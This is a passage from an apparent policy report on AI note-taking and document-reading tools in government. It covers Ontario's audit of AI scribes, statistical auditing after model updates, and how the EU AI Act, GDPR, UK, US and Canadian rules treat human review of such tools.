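Outside audits can reveal weaknesses in tests by an office or its suppliers. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Auditor General of Ontario on 12 May 2026, examined how the province had approved 20 AI scribes. These tools process speech, so some of their errors may come from misrecognized speech. Their error rates don't apply to document readers, but both kinds of tool can invent, change or omit content in text that a professional is supposed to check.

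Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, sent every supplier the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The suppliers produced the notes themselves and sent them back. Medical professionals from two health agencies compared the notes with the conversations, and the auditor later reviewed their comments. Some news reports, including TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, incorrectly say that the auditor's office ran the tests.

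| Problem in the notes | Approved tools affected |
|---|---|
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Invented content, such as a referral or "no masses found" | 9 of 20 |
| Key details of mental health problems missing in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Such details missing in both tests | 6 of 20 |

Every approved tool had at least one kind of problem, and 85% left out something important at least once. The auditor's summary chart counts only the six tools with omissions in both tests, and the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) repeats this figure as 30%.

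These percentages are shares of tools, not of notes. With two recordings per tool, the test could show that a tool makes serious errors but not how often. Nor could it show that a tool is safe. If a tool wrote two notes without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 78% with 95% confidence. (The rule of three does not work for such a small sample, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

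The test may also have been too easy. The suppliers had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched them produce the notes. A supplier could have processed a recording several times and sent in the best result. The auditor recommended live demonstrations for this reason.

The results had little influence on which tools Ontario approved. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points available, compared with 159 for a supplier's presence in Ontario. A supplier needed 371 points in total, but there was no minimum score for accuracy, so it could score zero on accuracy and still qualify. The approved tools scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

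### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had come up in testing, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). In a Canadian Press report published by CJME, he said the software was "not actually in operational use with doctors". But he also said that doctors using AI scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. The auditor, Shelley Spence, pointed out that her own doctor used one.

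Crawford was right that the errors came from procurement tests, not from patients' records. But this is a weak defence, because Ontario approved all 20 tools after those tests, and doctors could buy them under the arrangement from April 2025. Nobody has published a test of the notes that doctors signed off after using these tools, so it is unclear how many of the errors doctors catch.

Officials also said they had received no reports of patient harm from the roughly 5,000 doctors who use AI scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate of harm only if someone had checked all 5,000 doctors. Harm can go unreported because a patient may not know that their notes list the wrong drug, and a doctor who missed the error cannot report it.

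Doctors interviewed by medical journalist Wendy Glauser considered the tools accurate when combined with their own review. That may be true for careful reviewers, but doctors who missed an error would give the same answer.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give security, bias and accuracy more weight. It also agreed to explore with suppliers whether the software could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed each note. This would at least show who was responsible for the note. To learn how well the review works, the province would have to compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, which would require patients' consent.

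### Auditing again after a model update

The Ontario findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. The C.D. Howe Institute notes that accuracy can change as the tools develop, so they need regular evaluation. The auditor's office checks progress on its recommendations after two years and again after five. Suppliers may replace the underlying model several times before the first check, so the office that uses a tool needs its own audits between checks.

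An office that audits a small sample will often miss an increase in errors. Suppose an update doubles the running example's rate of remaining errors from 0.39% to 0.78%. The expected number of errors in a sample of 1,000 fields rises from about four to about eight. If the office investigates only when it finds eight or more, it will miss the doubling almost half the time. With 5,000 fields, the expected number rises from about 20 to about 39, and the office would almost always notice.

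An office can detect a change in the model itself with much less work by running the old and new versions on the same stored documents. Staff then need to check only the fields on which the two versions disagree, because errors they share do not affect the difference between their error counts. Suppose the versions disagree on 100 of 10,000 fields. A clerk spends about 25 minutes checking those 100 against the scans and finds that the old version was right on 65, the new one on 30 and neither on 5. The new version therefore makes 35 more errors per 10,000 fields, and the office has good reason to delay the update.

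For this comparison, the office needs to keep some old documents and have access to both versions, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. The comparison measures only the model's own errors. The confidence threshold may work differently with the new version, and reviewers may check less carefully if they hear that the software has improved. The office therefore also needs a new random sample of records released after the update.

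## What the law requires of human oversight

Few laws specify how accurately an office must read a form. Most rules on AI in government apply to software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Document-reading software only reports what a page contains, but an official who acts on a wrong report can still make a wrong decision. Whether a rule covers this software depends on how the rule distinguishes preparing a decision from making one.

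### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these uses, which include evaluating who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare services, and helping authorities examine asylum applications. Mr Adler's application for home nursing would fall within the list.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it meets any one of four conditions. The two that matter most for systems that read documents are performing only a "narrow procedural task" and performing only a "preparatory task" before somebody assesses the case. The exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics, such as health or reliability.

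The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of both tasks. The table applies them to Mr Adler's file.

| What the system does | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Converts the scan to text and files the letter under "medical records" | Exempt |
| Copies the insulin dose into a field | Probably exempt |
| Writes a neutral summary of the letter | Probably exempt |
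| Labels the letter "useful" or "less useful" | High-risk |
| Judges from the letter how urgently he needs care | High-risk |
| Recommends how many hours of nursing he should get | High-risk |

The entries for the dose and the summary are based on analogy with examples in the draft. The draft exempts a chatbot that tells a case handler a fact such as an applicant's age, and a tool that writes neutral summaries of asylum interviews. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular applicant's eligibility is high-risk under the draft, because its answers influence the decision.

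Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because the category depends on the system's purpose. Nor does splitting the system into parts. If a summary feeds into a program that ranks applicants, the European Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system.

Many offices use general chatbots not designed for benefit claims. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission treats such a product as high-risk if its documentation presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An office that uses an ordinary AI tool for a high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of the company that made it.

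### Wrong readings from an exempt tool

The exemption depends on a system's task, not its error rate. Once a system meets one of the four conditions, the draft requires no separate risk assessment. A document reader that misreads one dose in ten therefore has the same status as one that misreads one in 10,000.

Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory text, justifies this on the ground that preparatory output has very little potential effect on the assessment that follows. That is reasonable for a program that sorts letters into folders, but much less so for one that copies "10 units" from a letter into a field, because the official may never look at the letter.

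Under the draft, a tool that summarises asylum interviews loses the exemption if it introduces elements that the applicant did not state. The draft does not make clear whether this refers to what the tool's maker intended or to what the tool actually does. Judging by intention fits the Act better, because classification depends on intended purpose, but it would let a tool that invents facts by accident keep the exemption. Judging by actual output fits the Commission's instruction to interpret the exemption narrowly. Few current models would then qualify, since the newest ones in Vectara's test added unsupported statements to at least 6.5% of their summaries.

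Omissions are harder to fit into the scheme. A tool that organises an asylum file qualifies for the exemption only if it leaves no item out, and one that sorts visa papers must not hide any. But every summary leaves something out, and the draft does not specify how much a neutral summary may omit. The summary that omitted the departure of Mr Adler's daughter contained no opinion or invented fact, so it would probably count as neutral. It could still change the decision, although the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions. Finding out whether a summary does so would mean comparing decisions made with and without the missing fact, and the draft does not require this comparison.

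There is a good case for some exemption, because without one a program that turns scans into text would need the same safeguards and paperwork as one that decides claims. The maker of an exempt system still has to document why it is exempt and register it in an EU database, where an office can look it up before buying. National authorities can overrule the classification and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These checks should catch a ranking tool that its maker has labelled as a summary tool, but not a summary tool that makes many mistakes.

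The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Logs, overseers and automation bias

The Act divides the duties for non-exempt systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the office that uses it.

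| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to decide their case |

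Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, and it requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Awareness alone may not help much, since seeing wrong values at the start did not help people in the emissions experiment.

None of these articles sets a minimum for c, the share of errors that reviewers catch, or requires an office to measure it. The Act is stricter about identifying people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and migration, but the Act does not require this confirmation for a dose.

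The logging duty also requires less detail than the check record described earlier. A log could show that the software processed Mr Adler's letter at 10:42 without preserving the two passages it compared. An office that wants those passages kept should require this in its contract with the supplier.

### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. Those for Annex III were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted a law postponing them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards matter because a company that follows them can presume it complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the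 standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

| Systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest, according to the European Commission. An agency that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Suppliers often replace the underlying model, but it is not settled whether that counts as a significant change.

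The July law also weakened a duty that covers exempt tools. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, and an office could probably meet this requirement by offering a short course.

### Data protection and heavy reliance on an output

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. An office where an official signs every decision might assume that its decisions are not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply.

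A Court of Justice ruling in December 2023 made that assumption riskier to rely on. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the decision and the lender had made it. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose their protection whenever one company produced the score and another acted on it.

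The ruling extends more easily to some document-reading systems than to others. Suppose a system reads Mr Adler's letter and classifies his case as routine, and officials almost never move a routine case to the urgent queue. The classification resembles a credit score because it is an evaluation of him that officials nearly always follow. A misread dose fits the ruling less well, because copying a number does not involve evaluating anyone. A court could still conclude that the office had decided automatically if a rule used the number and nobody looked at the file.

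The GDPR's accuracy principle is more useful for plain misreadings because it applies whether or not anyone makes a decision. An office has to keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase data that is wrong. People can also ask to see their data and have errors corrected, but they usually have to know about an error before they can ask for a correction. The same principle applies in the UK, where it would have covered the London patient's false diabetes diagnosis as soon as it entered his record.

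The UK changed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, as long as they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a purely formal signature is not enough. But the test concerns the person's part in the decision, so an official who decides carefully on the basis of a wrong summary may well count as meaningfully involved.

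### The legal opinion on the UK asylum tools

The main British dispute over a summary tool concerns the Home Office's two asylum tools, one for interviews and one that searches country policy. The government's defence is that officials must read all the evidence and make the decision themselves. In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published an 84-page opinion by three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They argue that the tools create new text that officials then consider, so a tool can affect a decision by leaving facts out. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their grounds, most of which do not depend on who makes the final decision:

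- **Inquiry.** A public body has to take reasonable steps to inform itself. The barristers argue that this requires the Home Office to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, and whether it could save the same time without AI.
- **Relevant evidence.** An official has to consider everything important that the applicant said. Relying on a summary that omits some of it could make the decision unlawful.
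- **Mistakes of fact.** A decision that depends on an important factual error can be unlawful, even if the official made it in good faith.
- **Fairness.** Applicants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI, how it is using it, and what the summary contains.
- **Data protection and equality.** The interviews contain sensitive information about matters such as religion and sexual orientation. The Home Office also has to consider how the tools affect different groups.

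The fairness argument matters most in practice, because the others are hard to use without it. An applicant who has never seen the summary cannot show that it left out a threat. The refusal letter may reveal an invented fact, but if the summary omitted a threat, the letter might read as though the official had considered the threat and given it little weight.

The opinion is legal advice that a campaign group commissioned, and no court is known to have ruled on the tools. The Home Office would probably reply that an official who reads the full transcript considers all the evidence, whatever the summary contains. That reply is sound if officials do read the full transcripts, but the shorter review times in the pilot give some reason to doubt it. The Home Office could reduce that doubt by checking decisions against the transcripts.

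Government guidance, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, also requires departments to publish a record of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. According to Alsherif and Deen, neither asylum tool appears in these records. A department could argue that a summary does not significantly influence a decision, but that would be hard to reconcile with buying the tool to change how officials work through a case.

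The AI Playbook, published for government staff in February 2025, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages". Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles and referred to the pilots in its explanation. That explanation is reasonable for the pilots, which took place in 2024, before the Playbook existed, but it doesn't cover the interview tool's rollout in April 2026. The Home Office has also refused to disclose the tool's instructions and has published no data protection or equality assessment, though it may have carried them out.

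### "A principal basis" for a US federal decision

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. An agency has to test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who use it, and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the requirements has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

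A summary can be a principal basis for a decision even if it recommends nothing. If a claims rater denies a veteran's asthma claim because the summary lists no treatment, the summary has largely determined the result. The federal personnel office's general exception for independently reviewed output is a problem when nobody has measured how carefully officials review that output. An agency that wrongly believes its staff read the records could classify the tool as low-impact and skip the testing that might have shown they don't.

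The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. Neither would have required a check on the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo.

### Canada's directive and a refusal based on invented duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers a wider range of systems than the EU or US rules. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace the judgment of the person who makes an administrative decision. The department must complete and publish an impact assessment, monitor results, check data quality and offer people a way to challenge decisions. A person must make the final decision in the highest-impact cases.

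The immigration department distinguishes its document tools from decision tools in its AI strategy, according to an opinion article by Natasha Tusikov and Blayne Haggart in Policy Options. The department says its tools for summarising and producing documents do not reject applications or recommend rejection. It rates those uses as low risk and AI that informs decision-makers as medium risk, although a summary would seem to assist an official's judgment.

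Tusikov and Haggart also describe a case that is hard to reconcile with this distinction. The department refused a woman permanent residence because her job duties did not match the Canadian experience she had claimed. It acknowledged using generative AI, which had invented the duties. Tusikov and Haggart blame the algorithm for the refusal but do not describe what the official did. If the official relied on the invented duties, the tool could have caused the refusal without recommending anything. A summary also informs the person who reads it, so the line between the department's low and medium ratings is unclear.

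Canadian courts can correct such a decision without classifying the software. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant objected that a refusal was based on Chinook, a program that assembles application data for visa officers. The Federal Court accepted that the software had assembled some of the input but found that an officer had made the decision. It then asked whether the decision was reasonable given the record. A refusal based on invented job duties should fail that test, if the applicant discovers the invention and can afford to challenge the refusal.

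### Drug-safety reports: rules for copying data

Drug-safety law, by contrast, regulates the copying of information itself. When a doctor or patient reports a suspected side effect, a drug company has to enter the details in a database and send serious cases to regulators within a fixed time. Regulators look for patterns across many thousands of reports. No single report is decisive, but a wrong dose or a missing symptom can still hide a danger.

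The European Medicines Agency's guideline on reports of suspected adverse drug reactions, Module VI of its good pharmacovigilance practices, sets rules for data entry. Companies should leave the reporter's information unaltered and avoid filling gaps by inference. They should check the accuracy of data entry, either systematically or through regular random samples. They should train data entry staff and confirm that they can do the work well.

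Under these rules, changing a dose of 16 units to 10 is a failure whether a clerk or a language model does it, even if no one acts on the wrong dose. The random samples would also let the company estimate how many errors remain. A benefits agency could adopt the same rules without having to determine whether its document reader makes decisions.

Regulators also inspect companies without waiting for a complaint. In 2012, British inspectors found that Roche had collected about 80,000 reports through a support programme for US patients without properly assessing whether the reports described side effects. About 15,000 of them concerned patients who had died, though possibly from their illnesses. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that a company can miss reports on this scale despite strict rules, and that inspectors can find problems that complaints might never have revealed.

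### Who enforces these rules

| Rules | Who enforces them | Known enforcement over an AI document reader |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | National market surveillance authorities | Not possible before December 2027 |
| GDPR and its UK version | Data protection authorities and courts | None known |
| UK administrative law | Courts, when an applicant sues | None known |
| UK transparency standard and AI Playbook | Government itself | None known |
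| US memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies and the White House budget office | None known |
| Canada's directive | Departments and the Treasury Board | None known |
| EU drug-safety rules | Medicines regulators | None known |

Data protection authorities can punish a public body for inaccurate records. In 2022, the Dutch authority fined the national tax administration €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist, partly because the list contained wrong and outdated information. The accuracy principle would apply in the same way to records made by an AI document reader, though the blacklist was not made by one.

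The lack of enforcement is weak evidence that offices comply, because silent errors seldom lead to complaints and several of these rules leave the government to supervise itself. An inspector general and an auditor general carried out the most thorough outside examinations so far, of the veterans' claims software and Ontario's note-taking tools respectively. Both had broad powers to examine public bodies and did not need an AI-specific law.

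### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the US scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as reliably noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that by assuming people can do this, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems. A supervised system appears safe, and when something goes wrong, the supervisor can take the blame instead of the officials who bought the system and the company that made it.

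In response to errors, Ontario's minister, the Home Office and the London patient's health service all pointed to the person who reviews the output or makes the decision. None of them said how many errors that person catches. These examples do not prove that the promise of review led anyone to buy a tool they would otherwise have rejected.

One reply to Green is that his evidence comes largely from algorithms that make predictions. A judge who sees a score for the risk of reoffending cannot look up the right answer, but an official who sees an insulin dose can compare it with the letter. People in the emissions experiment caught 82% of confused digits. The reply is strong for single values with the source beside them but weaker for summaries, where finding an omission means reading the whole document.

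In the AI Act's defence, it also sets requirements for the accuracy, testing and logging of high-risk systems, and a provider cannot remove those duties by adding a reviewer. However, a document reader that qualifies as preparatory is exempt from all of them. In the draft's example of a chatbot that supplies facts, the exemption is justified partly because the case handler must review the information. This is close to what Green warns about, because the expected review helps to exempt the tool from the rules that would have required testing.

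Review also takes time, which few of these rules guarantee. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' available time. In the running example, 40,000 fields at 15 seconds each need about 167 hours. If the office has only 100 hours, reviewers have to skip 40% of the fields or spend nine seconds on each. The office may still have a reviewer's approval on every file. The "necessary support" in Article 26 arguably includes enough time, but the Act gives no figure.

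Hiring more reviewers may only postpone a shortage of them. Naito calculates that if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the shortage by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and meant for fields such as patents and court filings, where AI lets people submit much more material. Benefit claims will probably grow more slowly because only so many people need help, although AI could make each claim longer. Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review. For home nursing, that could leave somebody waiting for care, and Naito acknowledges that delay has ethical drawbacks.

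Abolishing human review and changing nothing else would be a poor response to Green, because reviewers catch many errors and people would lose the official who can hear their objection. Green proposes making agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review its case. This would slow adoption, and the evidence would go out of date when the supplier changed the model.

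For document readers, though, seeded errors and audit samples make the evidence fairly easy to collect. Checking a random sample of 5,000 released fields takes a clerk about 21 hours. Of the rules discussed here, only the drug-safety guideline specifically calls for random checks on how accurately staff have copied data.
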